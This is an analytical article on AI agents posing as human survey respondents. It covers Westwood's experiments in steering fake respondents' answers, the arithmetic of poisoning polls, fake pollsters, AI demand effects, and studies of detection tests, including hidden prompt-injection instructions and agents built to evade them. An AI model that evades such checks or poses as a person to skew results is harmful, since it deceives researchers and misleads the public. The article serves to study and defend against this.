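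But a more capable model won't necessarily be more willing to deceive. Two of the 2025 models didn't give the human answer to the question about pi, and developers could train later ones to be more honest about what they are. Westwood doubts developers will try very hard. At the same conference, he said AI companies don't want to encourage fake survey-taking but do want models capable enough to do it.

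Researchers can improve their checks too. Westwood tested his program on questions that were already public. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran AI agents with an enhanced version of his prompt, and their new tests caught every agent that worked without human help. Westwood expects AI to eventually defeat each new detection method.

Westwood may be right about that, but his experiment can't settle it. The 99.8% is a reasonable lower bound on how well an AI can answer old attention checks, but not on how often one would get through a well-guarded survey, which he never measured.

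## How many fake answers would it take to change an election poll?

To change a poll's result, an attacker would need fake respondents that all favor the same side. Westwood tested in two experiments how easily his program could be made to do this. He then calculated how many fake respondents it would have taken to change the results of real polls from the 2024 presidential election.

### Steering the answers

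In the first experiment, Westwood asked his personas to name America's main military rival. With the usual prompt, 86.3% named China and 13.7% named Russia. He then added one sentence to the prompt: "Never explicitly or implicitly answer in a way that is negative toward China". The share naming China fell to 11.7%, and 88.0% named Russia. When he replaced China with Russia in that sentence, every persona named China.

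The added sentence doesn't mention military rivals, so the model had to infer that calling a country a rival is negative toward it. Someone running an older bot would have needed to know the question in advance and specify which box to tick. The operator doesn't need to write in English either. When Westwood translated the whole prompt into Russian, Mandarin and Korean, the program still gave correct answers in English.

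In the second experiment, he told the program to give answers favorable to one party, but to report its own party accurately.

| | No instruction | Favor Democrats | Favor Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of President Trump | 34.3% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Would vote Republican in 2028 | 38.3% | 1.0% | 97.3% |
| Would vote Democratic in 2028 | 56.3% | 99.0% | 2.7% |

The paper calls the first row "net" approval, but the figures are the share who approve. Net approval normally means approval minus disapproval, which would be about −30 with no instruction, −100 with the Democratic instruction and +97 with the Republican one.

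The personas' stated party barely changed. In all three versions, 30% to 32% called themselves Democrats and 23% to 27% called themselves Republicans, which makes the fakes harder to correct for. Many pollsters weight their samples by party, counting some respondents more and others less until the mix of Democrats and Republicans is right. This would correct much of the error if every fake claimed to be a Republican, but it does much less when fakes call themselves Democrats and say they will vote Republican.

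Westwood says a poll made up entirely of these respondents would fool nobody, since no president has an approval rating of 98% or 0%. He worries instead about "poisoning", in which someone adds a few fake respondents to a sample of real people.

### Reversing a lead

Westwood collected seven top-tier national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents each. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

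The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a poll has n real respondents and one candidate leads by d, written as a fraction, so that a one-point lead is 0.01. The leader has n × d more supporters in the sample than the rival. Each fake who backs the rival closes that gap by one, so the rival moves ahead once the number of fakes, k, is larger than the gap:

k > n × d

In a poll of 1,599 respondents, a one-point lead is a gap of 15.99 people, so 16 fake answers would reverse it. Reversing a three-point lead would take 48. Westwood's highest figure, 52, would correspond to a lead of about 3.3 points in a poll of average size.

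If a pollster stops at exactly 1,599 respondents, each fake takes a real person's place, but 16 fakes are still enough for a one-point lead. In Westwood's study, 2.7% of the fakes given the Republican instruction still chose the Democrat, which raises the number needed to 17.

These numbers are small mostly because the leads were small. If a candidate is truly ahead by one point, about a third of polls of this size with no fake answers will still show the other candidate ahead, because of chance differences in who is sampled. A careful reader therefore wouldn't have put much faith in a one-point lead anyway.

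If fakes make up 1% of a sample and all back the same candidate, they move the lead by about one point, whatever the size of the poll. Westwood told Mother Jones in January 2026 that at least 4% of the responses in his recent experiment on a major survey platform were nonhuman, and that this was enough to flip a close result. If they all backed the same candidate, it would be, because they would move the lead by about four points. But people who run bots for the survey fees have no reason to favor a candidate. Without a partisan instruction, Westwood's personas preferred the Democrat by 18 points. If 4% of a sample answered like that, a tied race would move by only about 0.7 points.

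### Getting past the margin of error

Westwood also calculated that 55 to 97 fake answers would put the trailing candidate ahead by more than the poll's margin of error.

The margin of error describes how far a poll is likely to be off because it happened to reach some people and not others. Pollsters usually set it so that 95% of samples would land within that distance of the true figure. For a candidate with about half the vote, it is

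1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n)

which comes to 2.45 percentage points for 1,599 people. This is the figure that normally appears in a news report, and it applies to one candidate's share. The margin for the lead is about twice as large, 4.9 points here, because in a two-way race any supporters that one candidate gains by chance are ones the other loses.

The choice of margin makes a big difference to the number of fakes. With k fakes in the sample, the rival leads by k − nd people out of n + k. For that lead to exceed a margin m, the attacker needs

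k > n × (d + m) ÷ (1 − m)

For a poll of 1,599 people, this gives:

| Original lead | Fakes to reverse it | Fakes to pass the margin for one share (2.45 points) | Fakes to pass the margin for the lead (4.9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 57 | 100 |
| 2 points | 32 | 73 | 117 |
| 3 points | 48 | 90 | 133 |

Westwood's range seems to match the third column, and his own numbers almost rule out the fourth, which uses the margin for the lead. One of his seven polls took 52 fakes to reverse, and none took more than 97 to pass the margin, so that poll needed at most 45 more to pass it. If he had used the margin for the lead, 45 more would be enough only in a poll of about 550 people or fewer. A gap of 52 people in a poll that small would be a lead of more than nine points, but Westwood describes these polls as close.

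So Westwood almost certainly used the smaller margin, which is the wrong one for deciding whether a lead is real. A three-point lead in a poll of this size is still within the margin for a lead. An attacker would need roughly one and a half times the number of fake answers in Westwood's range, or more, to create a lead larger than that margin.

That many fakes would also be easier to spot. In a sample with 480 real Democrats, 16 fakes following the Republican instruction would include about five who call themselves Democrats. Those five would raise the share of Democrats voting Republican by about one point, which nobody would notice. With 100 fakes, the share would rise by nearly six points, and an analyst who checks how each party's supporters are voting might become suspicious. The attacker could avoid this by making most of the fakes independents.

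### Moving a polling average

News organizations and forecasters often average many polls so that one odd result matters less. Westwood simulated an attack on only five polls in a series of ten. He found that fewer than 30 fake responses in each of the five, with samples of 1,500, could make a narrow lead in the average look like a statistical tie.

In a poll of 1,500 people, 30 fake answers for the trailing candidate turn a one-point lead into a one-point deficit. If that happens in five of ten such polls, the average lead falls from one point to zero. That takes 150 fakes among about 15,000 respondents, the same 1% as before. Averaging polls doesn't raise the share of fakes needed, but the attacker has to get into several polls.

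Each of the five polls moves by only two points. The margin of error on a lead in a poll that size is about five points, so none of the shifts would stand out. Westwood is right that this would be hard to detect by looking at the results.

*Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*, from the poll-averaging website FiftyPlusOne, explains that averaging helps because different firms' errors don't fully overlap. Fake respondents in several polls would create a shared error. This may be easier than it sounds, because suppliers resell respondents to one another and two pollsters could unknowingly buy the same fake accounts. But many forecasters adjust for firms that consistently lean toward one party. If the fakes stayed in the same five firms' polls for months, that adjustment would probably remove some of their effect.

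Presidential elections also have far more polls than most subjects. Westwood points out that other issues often have few polls, so a single survey can shape the news coverage. An attacker who wanted to mislead people about support for a trade policy might only need to add fake answers to one poll.

### What a real poll would change

Westwood calculated the number of fakes needed from the sample size and the lead, without putting any into a real election poll. The calculation gives the same answer whether anyone can join a poll or nobody can volunteer for it. But for many of the best-known polls, whether any fakes could get in matters more than how many it would take. Westwood thinks river samples are the most exposed, and that polls which dial random phone numbers or draw home addresses are probably immune. He also told Mother Jones that surveys from YouGov, Pew and major news outlets were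 likely still free of AI.

On an opt-in panel, the attacker also has to wait for an invitation. Suppose a panel has 100,000 members, and one in ten answers when invited. To get 1,599 respondents, the pollster would invite about 16% of the members. An attacker whose accounts always answer would need about 100 accounts to expect 16 in the sample, and would have to create or buy every one. A larger panel would require more accounts.

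Weighting can make an attack easier or harder. Suppose adults under 30 are 20% of voters but only 10% of the people who answered. The pollster will count each respondent under 30 about twice, so an attacker whose fakes all claim to be under 30 needs only about half as many. Fakes who claim to belong to an overrepresented group will count for less.

Quotas limit how many fake answers someone can submit under one demographic profile. A pollster who has enough women over 65, for example, will turn away any more. But the quotas for people who are hard to find stay open longest, and bogus respondents already tend to claim they are young or Hispanic.

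Fraudulent responses undermined a YouGov survey of churchgoing in England and Wales. YouGov's online polls had shown monthly attendance among 18- to 24-year-olds rising from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024, and the Bible Society used them to announce a "quiet revival". Lamb (2026) reports in CNN's *No miraculous rebirth of UK churchgoing, polling firm admits* that the society withdrew its report after YouGov found fraudulent respondents in the 2024 data. YouGov said that trying to reach young people and ethnic minorities had made the survey more vulnerable to fraud. It didn't attribute the fraud to AI.

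The 2024 poll had 13,146 respondents, but even in a sample that large, fake answers can distort the results for smaller groups. With young people's true church attendance still at 4%, the poll would have shown 16% if one in eight of its young respondents were fakes who all claimed to go to church.

### Inventing the whole poll

Someone who wants a false number in the news can also skip the survey and make up the results. In August 2026, an unknown organization called Median Strategies published fake polls of races in Los Angeles, Wisconsin and Nevada. Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass's reelection campaign shared the one that showed her about 12 points ahead. Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls* reports that a recent college graduate had created the polls alone.

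According to AP's *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne left the polls out of their polling averages because Median hadn't given basic information, such as who ran it, and didn't reply when they asked. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, admitted that the polls might have been included if Median had given plausible answers.

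Another fake pollster, Wedgewood Polls, had already done that. It appeared in June 2026, and when FiftyPlusOne and the Times asked who was behind it and how it worked, it answered. *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) says the website's staff had confirmed that one of the two people Wedgewood named had worked in polling. The Times eventually included 15 Wedgewood polls in its tracker, and the election site Decision Desk HQ included 17.

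FiftyPlusOne became suspicious of Wedgewood's numbers in Mississippi. It ran its own survey on the platform Wedgewood claimed to use, and the results strengthened its doubts, according to Business Standard's *Fake poll on US midterm elections spooks media houses, politicians*. On October 15, Wedgewood sent FiftyPlusOne raw data that also turned out to be fake. When FiftyPlusOne asked for comment five days later, Wedgewood announced that it had fabricated nearly everything as an "experimental project". Greenwood (2026), in *'It's Misinformation'*, notes that Wedgewood still claimed to have conducted one real poll, in Nebraska, with donors' money.

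The fake polls had little effect on most averages. The Western Journal's *Polling Group Trusted by Mainstream Outlets Admits Its Polls Were Fake* (2026) quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who found that they favored Democrats by about one point more than other polls. When he removed them, the biggest change was in Michigan's Senate race, where the Democrat's lead fell from 3.6 points to 3.0, partly because he added a new poll at the same time. Blaze News' *'DON'T TRUST THE POLLS'* (2026) reports that Decision Desk HQ's projected seat totals didn't change, and that The Economist's estimate of the Democrats' chance of winning Mississippi's Senate seat fell from 7.1% to 5.5%.

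Mississippi had few other polls to dilute the fake ones. Talking Points Memo's *New Entrant Pollster Was Publishing All Fake Polls* says Wedgewood's poll had seemed to be the only independent one of the Senate race there.

A fake poll can also do harm without moving an average much. On June 29, Wedgewood published a poll of Michigan's Democratic Senate primary that put state senator Mallory McMorrow at 9%, far behind her two rivals. She left the race six days later. McMorrow says the poll dried up her donations, and a strategist who ran a group supporting her says several donors cited it when they withdrew. But Ynetnews' *‘It killed us’* points out that other polls showed her behind too, so nobody can say how much difference the fake one made.

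The numbers also spread to chatbots. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) examined about 152,000 answers that seven AI and search services gave to voters' questions between July and October. Of these, 869 quoted a Wedgewood poll, covering 15 of the 63 races it tracked. Most cited a website that collects polls, so the fake numbers appeared to come from a respectable source.

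Inventing whole polls takes much less work than poisoning real ones. In Westwood's simulation, moving a ten-poll average by one point takes about 150 fake respondents spread over five polls. Adding two invented polls, each six points off, to the ten real ones would have the same effect without requiring any panel accounts. Morris (2026), one of the FiftyPlusOne staff who exposed Wedgewood, writes that AI tools have made it trivial to fabricate a poll's paperwork and its results, including breakdowns by group.

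An invented poll comes from a fake pollster, so someone who checks its story can expose it. A poisoned poll would come from an honest firm with a good reputation, and nearly all of its raw data would come from real people. An attacker might therefore accept the extra trouble of poisoning a real poll, but Wedgewood managed for four months without doing so.

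## How would AI answers distort research that nobody is trying to rig?

Even when nobody tells an AI to favor one side, its answers can distort research if they differ from people's in a consistent way. Westwood looked for such a difference in survey experiments, which randomly assign people to groups that see different versions of a question. Researchers call the gap between the groups' answers the treatment effect.

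### Guessing what the researcher hopes to find

A demand effect occurs when participants change their answers because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to find. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne warned that participants try to be "good subjects" by working out the hypothesis and helping to confirm it, so an experiment could succeed just because they wanted to help.

People rarely seem to adjust their answers to fit the researcher's hypothesis in online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants. Only 33% of those who got no hint could pick the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Telling people the hypothesis beforehand didn't detectably change the treatment effects. Each person sees only one version of the question, so it takes some thought to work out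 what the researcher is comparing. Many also weren't paying attention, and couldn't identify the hypothesis they had read a few minutes earlier. A more recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

A language model processes all the text it is given, and its training data probably includes a lot of political science. Westwood gave his program two of the experiments that Mummolo and Peterson had repeated.

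The first, which the political scientists Tomz and Weeks published in 2013, describes a country that is developing nuclear weapons and asks whether the United States should attack it. Half the respondents read that the country is a democracy, and the other half read that it isn't. The hypothesis is that people are less willing to attack a democracy, which might help explain why democracies rarely fight each other.

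After answering, the program had to guess the purpose of the study. It was right in 84.7% of trials when the country was a democracy and 96.3% when it wasn't. Its answers also fit the hypothesis much better than people's did:

| | Favor striking a non-democracy | Favor striking a democracy | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Mummolo and Peterson) | 38.8% | 29.4% | 9.4 points |
| Westwood's program | 56.7% | 23.0% | 33.7 points |

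Westwood reports that the program's effect was 24.4 points larger than the one in this human sample and 22.2 points larger than the one Tomz and Weeks found. He used about 300 personas for each version, so chance could have moved the program's effect by roughly seven points either way, which is far too little to explain the difference.

A chart in his October 2025 manuscript gives human support as 50% and 41%, which doesn't match the table. Those numbers appear to be people's average position on a five-point scale, while the program's numbers on the same chart are the shares in favor. The error makes the program's answers look closer to people's on non-democracies than they were, and further from them on democracies. It doesn't affect the 24.4-point figure.

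In the second experiment, respondents read about a welfare recipient described as either lazy or unlucky and say whether the government should restrict access to welfare. The description's effect on the program's answers was only 3 points larger than its effect on people's. The effect on people was already very large, between 46 and 55 points in Mummolo and Peterson's online appendix.

### Mixing AI answers with human ones

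A contaminated experiment would contain mostly people. If a fraction p of the respondents are AIs, spread evenly between the two versions, then

measured effect = (1 − p) × human effect + p × AI effect

If 10% of respondents were AI, Westwood's figures would give an effect of 0.9 × 9.4 + 0.1 × 33.7, or about 11.8 points, which is a quarter larger than the real one. That result would not look wrong, especially to a researcher who expected a positive effect.

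Careless people, by contrast, shrink the measured effect. Someone who doesn't read the scenario gives the same answers whichever version they get, so the treatment has no effect on them. If 10% of the sample were careless people instead of AIs, the measured effect would fall to about 8.5 points. Researchers are used to this kind of error, which makes real effects harder to find but seldom creates false ones. In the strike experiment, one AI would raise the measured effect by about as much as two or three careless people would lower it.

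Westwood's greater concern is false positives. Say a hypothesis is wrong and people show no effect, but AI answers show a 34-point effect. If AI gives 10% of the answers, the measured effect is 3.4 points. Chance often produces a gap that large in an experiment with 1,000 respondents, but with 5,000 the same gap would be statistically significant more often than not. A larger sample would therefore make the false finding more convincing, even though larger samples normally protect against false findings.

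Westwood says that analysts have no simple rule for removing such answers. One possible clue in his data is that about a fifth of people chose "neither favor nor oppose", while the program did so in only 0.7% of trials for the non-democracy and never for the democracy. That difference would stand out if every respondent were an AI. If only 10% were, the share choosing "neither" for the non-democracy would fall from 22.8% to 20.6%, a drop nobody would notice.

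### Was the program confirming the hypothesis?

Westwood interprets the result as a demand effect, in which the program guesses the researcher's hypothesis and gives answers that support it. Dartmouth presents this interpretation as an established finding. According to a summary of a talk by Westwood from Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, he connected the effect to AI's tendency to cater to its users. But the program's user is whoever wants the survey fee, and the prompt tells it to answer as the persona would, so it isn't obvious why it would cater to the researcher.

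The program guessed the hypothesis only after it had answered, so its high rate of correct guesses doesn't prove that the hypothesis influenced its answers. A person can also recognize the purpose of an experiment and still answer honestly. Mummolo and Peterson found no reliable sign that people who were good at guessing hypotheses produced larger effects.

Another of their results fits Westwood's explanation better. They offered some Mechanical Turk workers a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. In the strike experiment, this raised the treatment effect from 9 to 23 points, using the full five-point scale converted to run from 0 to 100. The program's effect on the same scale was also about 23 points, so its answers helped the researcher about as much as those of people offered money to help. This may be a coincidence, though, and the same bonus had no effect on people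 from a Qualtrics panel.

The program could also have drawn its results from the published studies, which were probably in its training data, without inferring what the researcher wanted. But copying their numbers should have produced an effect of about 11 points, as Tomz and Weeks found. The program might have learned only the general idea that people are reluctant to attack democracies, and applied it too strongly.

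Or it may exaggerate people's tendencies, whatever the topic. Suppose real people of a certain type would favor striking a non-democracy 55% of the time and a democracy 45% of the time, an effect of 10 points. A model that always gives the likelier answer for this type would favor every strike on a non-democracy and oppose every strike on a democracy, an effect of 100 points. Westwood's personas showed the same pattern when nearly everyone aged 35 to 44 reported two children.

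Some of the difference may also come from people not reading the scenario. The same people's answers moved by 46 points or more in the welfare experiment, so at least about half of them must have read that question. If they read the strike scenario equally carefully, the effect among those who read it was at most about 20 points. Inattention could therefore explain a good part of the difference between people and the program, but not all of it.

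The welfare result fits poorly with most of these explanations. The program had plenty of room to increase the 50-point effect by confirming the hypothesis or exaggerating people's views, but the effect grew only slightly.

Mummolo and Peterson's work suggests a better test. In two experiments, they told some participants to expect one result and others to expect the opposite, with a plausible reason for each. Westwood could tell half his personas that researchers expect more support for attacking democracies. He could also use an experiment that no model has seen, and run it on people for comparison.

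| If the program… | Told to expect the opposite result | New, unpublished experiment |
|---|---|---|
| confirms the hypothesis | effect shrinks or reverses | effect is too large |
| remembers published findings | little change | most of the excess disappears |
| exaggerates how people answer | little change | effect is too large |

The first test has a weakness, since a model might treat a stated expectation as an instruction. A reversed effect would show that the program can conform to a hypothesis it is given, but not that it does so when it has to work the hypothesis out. Westwood could check this by hiding the purpose better, for example by describing many other features of the country, and seeing whether the effect shrinks.

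Which research is at risk depends on the explanation. A program that confirms whatever it infers the researcher believes would support wrong hypotheses as readily as right ones. One that exaggerates real tendencies would make true effects look too big, but would be less likely to produce false ones. If memory is the cause, this particular problem would have little effect on new research.

Westwood's paper covers only two experiments, so the size of the excess could be very different elsewhere. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) repeated an experiment on how people judge the accuracy of information. The language models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the sizes varied from model to model and didn't consistently match people's. Rothschild and colleagues don't discuss the demand-effect experiments in their critique of Westwood.

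### What happens when AI replaces everyone

Most surveys aren't experiments. They just ask what people think or do, and a study from Pew Research Center shows how AI answers to such questions differ from human ones. Pew tested a silicon sample, in which AI openly takes the place of the people surveyed. Researchers have tried silicon samples in psychology, economics, market research and political polling, hoping to save time and money. The results have been mixed, according to *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*

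Pew created a "digital twin" of each of several thousand real panelists, an AI respondent with that person's characteristics. The twins ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and took three surveys that the panelists had completed between January and April 2026. The January survey alone had 6,700 twins. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the twins answered one question at a time and could see their earlier answers, much like Westwood's program. Each twin got the questions in the same order and language as its human counterpart.

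Pew's twins were given far more information than the seven traits of Westwood's personas. A twin's profile included the panelist's religious attendance, county, recent votes, and 71 answers from a political survey the year before. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, took the role of a social scientist and added observations about the person.

The twins were still a poor substitute. Smith reports that they missed the human result by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of them. Pew's earlier comparison of human samples used different questions and found an average error of 5.8 points for opt-in panels.

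Some of Pew Research Center's largest misses were on foreign affairs, but the twins also misjudged everyday life:

| Answer | U.S. adults | AI twins |
|---|---|---|
| China benefits more than the U.S. from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| India has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| Iran's influence has stayed the same | 33% | 92% |
| I have trouble falling asleep some days | 36% | 77% |
| I have visited 10 or more countries | 13% | 1% |

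The twins also failed to keep up with events. Americans' approval of President Trump's performance fell from 37% in January to 34% in April. The twins put it at 46% both times, close to the real figure at the start of his term. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) traces most of the error to Republicans. By April, 69% of Republicans approved of Trump, compared with 88% of their twins. The twins were nearly right about Democrats, whose opinion had hardly changed.

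The twins' answers were also much less varied than people's. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the human panelists. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less a night, or ten hours or more, although 7% of Americans do one or the other. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a review of AI in psychological testing, also notes that AI answers can be less varied than human ones. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that the digital twins in a separate test, which Science News covered earlier in September, didn't reproduce the views of the people they copied either.

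Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, and Pew expects that newer ones could make smaller errors. But its comparison of two models suggests that the choice of model will still matter. Pew also gave the January survey to twins running on GPT-5.1. Their average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Claude's, and the two models went wrong on different questions. All of GPT's twins answered that they were dissatisfied with the country's direction, compared with 70% of Claude's and 69% of the humans. GPT tended to choose the ends of a scale, such as "extremely" or "not at all", while Claude tended to choose the middle.

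### What carries over to hidden AI answers

Pew studied surveys in which every respondent was an AI and the researchers knew it. Its results give only a rough idea of what would happen if a few AIs were mixed in undetected with real people, which it didn't measure. The mixing formula works for any percentage, so if 10% of respondents were AIs, an average error of 12 points would become 1.2 points, less than the error from chance in a typical poll. But on the question about trade with China, the share who think China benefits more would rise from 42% to nearly 48%.

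These estimates assume that hidden AIs answer like Pew's twins. The hidden AIs could easily do worse, because an AI on an opt-in panel may have little more than an age, a state and a party to work from.

Most of the loss of variety wouldn't carry over to the full sample, because the real people in it would still choose every answer option. The share of respondents who say they have visited ten or more countries would fall only from 13% to about 12%.

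Where AIs exaggerate the differences between groups, a sample that includes some AIs would exaggerate them too, but by less. In Pew's April survey, Republicans were 64 points more likely than Democrats to approve of Trump, and among the twins the difference was 80 points. A sample with 10% AIs in each party would show a difference of about 66 points, making the country look slightly more divided than it is. It would also understate the decline in Trump's approval between January and April by about a tenth, because the twins' view of him didn't change.

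A researcher who knew that 10% of the answers came from Claude could correct for some of this, but in practice would know neither the share nor the model. If the AIs in a sample ran on several models, their errors might partly cancel out. For example, 74% of Republicans had a favorable view of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., compared with 85% of their Claude twins, while 63% of their GPT twins viewed him unfavorably. But mixing the two models wouldn't help on a question like whether people worry about gasoline prices, where both greatly overestimated how many do.

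Real surveys may already contain this kind of distortion. Zhang and colleagues found more approval of using AI to take surveys among responses they suspected came from AI.

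## Can any test still tell an AI from a person?

Researchers could limit these distortions if they could find and remove the AI answers. The best evidence that they still can comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared 12 detection tests in an October 2026 PNAS paper. Unlike Westwood, they tried the tests on real people as well as on AI.

### Twelve tests and 211 people

Zhang and colleagues used several kinds of test that Westwood had used: an attention check, a question about impossible events, reverse shibboleths, a question about AI use, and tasks with sound or pictures. They added prompt injection tests, which put an instruction on the page in transparent text that software can read but people can't see. They also recorded how each respondent typed and used a slider, and collected a score from reCAPTCHA v3.

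They then had 211 people take the survey in person, with research assistants running the sessions. All of them were certainly human, so any test that flagged one as an AI was wrong. A test's false-positive rate is the share of real people it wrongly flags.

Three commercial agents, ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus, took the same survey. Their instructions ran to fewer than 150 words and included basic advice on avoiding detection. Zhang and colleagues counted a test as effective if fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of the agents failed it. Five of the 12 tests met both criteria.

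Some of the other seven tests caught almost nobody, human or AI. Attentive people and language models both pass a single attention check, so a correct answer doesn't help a researcher tell them apart. The attention check wasn't among the five effective tests, and neither were the questions about impossible events and AI use.

The remaining tests had the opposite problem, because more than 16% of the people failed them. A researcher relying on such a test would conclude that about one respondent in six was an AI, even on a platform with none. In a sample of 950 people and 50 AIs, a test that caught every AI but also failed 16% of the people would remove 152 people, so about three-quarters of those removed would be human. With a false-positive rate of 2.4%, it would remove only 23 people.

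### Why five of them worked

The most effective test analyzed typing, and it flagged every commercial agent that worked without human help and none of the 211 people. It checked for text that appeared unusually fast or at an unusually even pace, text with too few keystrokes behind it, and kinds of pasting that people don't normally do, while allowing for autocomplete. People pause to think and correct their mistakes as they type, but an agent has usually composed its answer before entering any of it, and its software then inserts the text by command.

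The next best test was a reverse shibboleth with several parts, a combination of questions that almost no one person could answer but a language model can, because it has learned something about nearly every subject. Zhang and colleagues had told the agents not to reveal superhuman abilities, but an agent still has to judge what an ordinary person would know, and Westwood's program misjudged this with the state capitals.

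Two prompt injection tests also qualified, one multiple-choice and one requiring a written response. In both, a hidden instruction called for a specific answer that people were unlikely to give. Many agents read a page's underlying text, where the hidden instruction looks much like the rest of the survey, so they may follow it.

The fifth was the score from reCAPTCHA v3, which is low for visits that look automated. Google doesn't fully explain the score, which depends partly on behavior on the page and the visitor's history.

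Zhang and colleagues point out that these tests pick up differences in how AI does a task. The tests don't require an AI to be worse than people at anything, so a more capable model wouldn't automatically pass them the way it would pass a harder reading question.

Together, the five tests flagged five of the 211 people, or 2.4%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. It's probably higher in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues chose these tests partly because the same 211 people rarely failed them, which biases the figure slightly downward. People at home may also look up an answer or paste in something they wrote elsewhere, which they are less likely to do in front of a research assistant. Some disabled respondents could be especially likely to be wrongly flagged, since a screen reader may read hidden text aloud and dictation software enters words without keystrokes.

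### Agents built to avoid detection

Commercial agents with simple instructions are easy to detect. To see whether better agents would escape detection, Zhang and colleagues added advice about their kinds of test to Westwood's prompt and ran the commercial agents again, both alone and with a person helping. They also asked independent experts to build agents that could complete the survey undetected. Experts who knew nothing about the survey's contents built six of these agents. The designer of a seventh knew all the tests and could try agents on the survey during development.

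| Respondent | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People, in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Commercial agents, simple instructions | 100% | 100% |
| Commercial agents, extended prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Comet with a person helping | 100% | 100% |
| Manus with a person helping | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Atlas with a person helping | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Six agents built without knowledge of the tests | 100% | 100% |
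| One agent built with full knowledge | 0% | 0% on four tests, no reCAPTCHA result |

The tests caught every agent that worked alone, except one whose designer knew the tests. Zhang and colleagues got the same result with open-source agent software, so commercial companies' safety restrictions don't explain it. Atlas went undetected a third of the time when a person helped it. Zhang and colleagues say a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered the detection rate in that case. The result still makes sense, because a person who does part of the work leaves human traces on the page.

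Four of the five tests never caught the agent built with full knowledge. Its designer didn't try to get around the fifth, reCAPTCHA, because that would have broken the terms of use for web browsers. The agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

Knowing the tests seems to have mattered more than skill, since six other experts failed at the first stage. But seven agents are too few to show how often a determined builder would succeed without that knowledge. The results also exclude runs in which an agent didn't finish the survey.

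### Cheaper agents fail different tests

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can build an agent without a commercial product, by downloading an open-weight model, which its developer has released for others to run, and connecting it to free software that controls a web browser. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents of this kind with two that combined free software with a commercial model and four that were fully commercial. Each agent completed the same survey about attitudes to AI 40 times in January and February 2026. The study also compared the agents' answers with those of 3,242 people on Prolific.

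Each agent failed at least one of the survey's 16 pass/fail checks, but the failures depended on the type of agent:

| | Three open agents | Two mixed agents | Four commercial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reCAPTCHA v3 score | 8–30% | 0% | 0–100% |
| Tried to paste text | 0% | 0% | 100% for two, 0% for two |
| Obeyed the most effective hidden instruction | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ticked a box that people can't see | 50–70% | 80–95% | 3–100% |
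| Running cost per survey | electricity only | $0.04–$0.60 | $0.05–$1.81 |

reCAPTCHA alone would have missed most of the open agents, and hidden instructions alone would have missed the commercial ones. Cloudflare, a service that many websites use to block bots, stopped none of the nine agents. It blocked a tenth, which the researchers then dropped from the study.

These results cast some doubt on prompt injection. In Zhang and colleagues' study, both hidden instructions caught more than 40% of the commercial agents. Rilla and colleagues hid six instructions in their survey, and the commercial agents ignored nearly all of them. The two teams hid the text differently and gave their agents different instructions, either of which could explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues' table can't resolve the doubt, because the typing test had already caught all the independent agents before the hidden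 instructions were applied. A respondent that obeys a strange hidden instruction is very probably an AI, but the test can't show whether the remaining respondents are people or AIs.

The running costs are far below the $6.23 agent's cost, but they exclude setup time and the computer, which in this study had a top-end graphics card. Nobody has shown that such a cheap agent could also pass Zhang and colleagues' tests. Rilla and colleagues measured how long their agents spent on each text box and whether they pasted text, but not their typing rhythm.

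### Are written answers the best clue?

Rilla and colleagues conclude that written answers separate agents from people better than timing or ratings do. They used software to turn each written answer into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. They then measured how far each agent's average was from the human average:

distance = √(sum of (human average − agent average)² ÷ variance)

The median distance for written answers was 21.1 for the open agents, 16.9 for the mixed ones and 16.0 for the commercial ones. All three were much larger than the distances for timing and ratings.

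The formula exaggerates that contrast because it adds up 1,024 differences for a written answer but uses only one for a completion time. A distance of 21.1 means that each of the 1,024 numbers typically differs by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A completion time that differed by the same amount would score only 0.66. With only 40 runs per agent, chance would produce a distance of about 5 even for an agent that wrote exactly like people. Many small differences can still add up to a useful signal, and the comparison between types of agent is fair because it uses the same measure. But a pollster can't tell from these distances how often a test based on them would be wrong about a particular respondent.

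Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, did measure errors of that kind. They took written answers from three surveys conducted before 2020, when language models weren't yet widely used, and used newer models to generate AI answers for comparison. Then they tested six existing detectors of AI-written text. Their main measure was the probability that a detector would score a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

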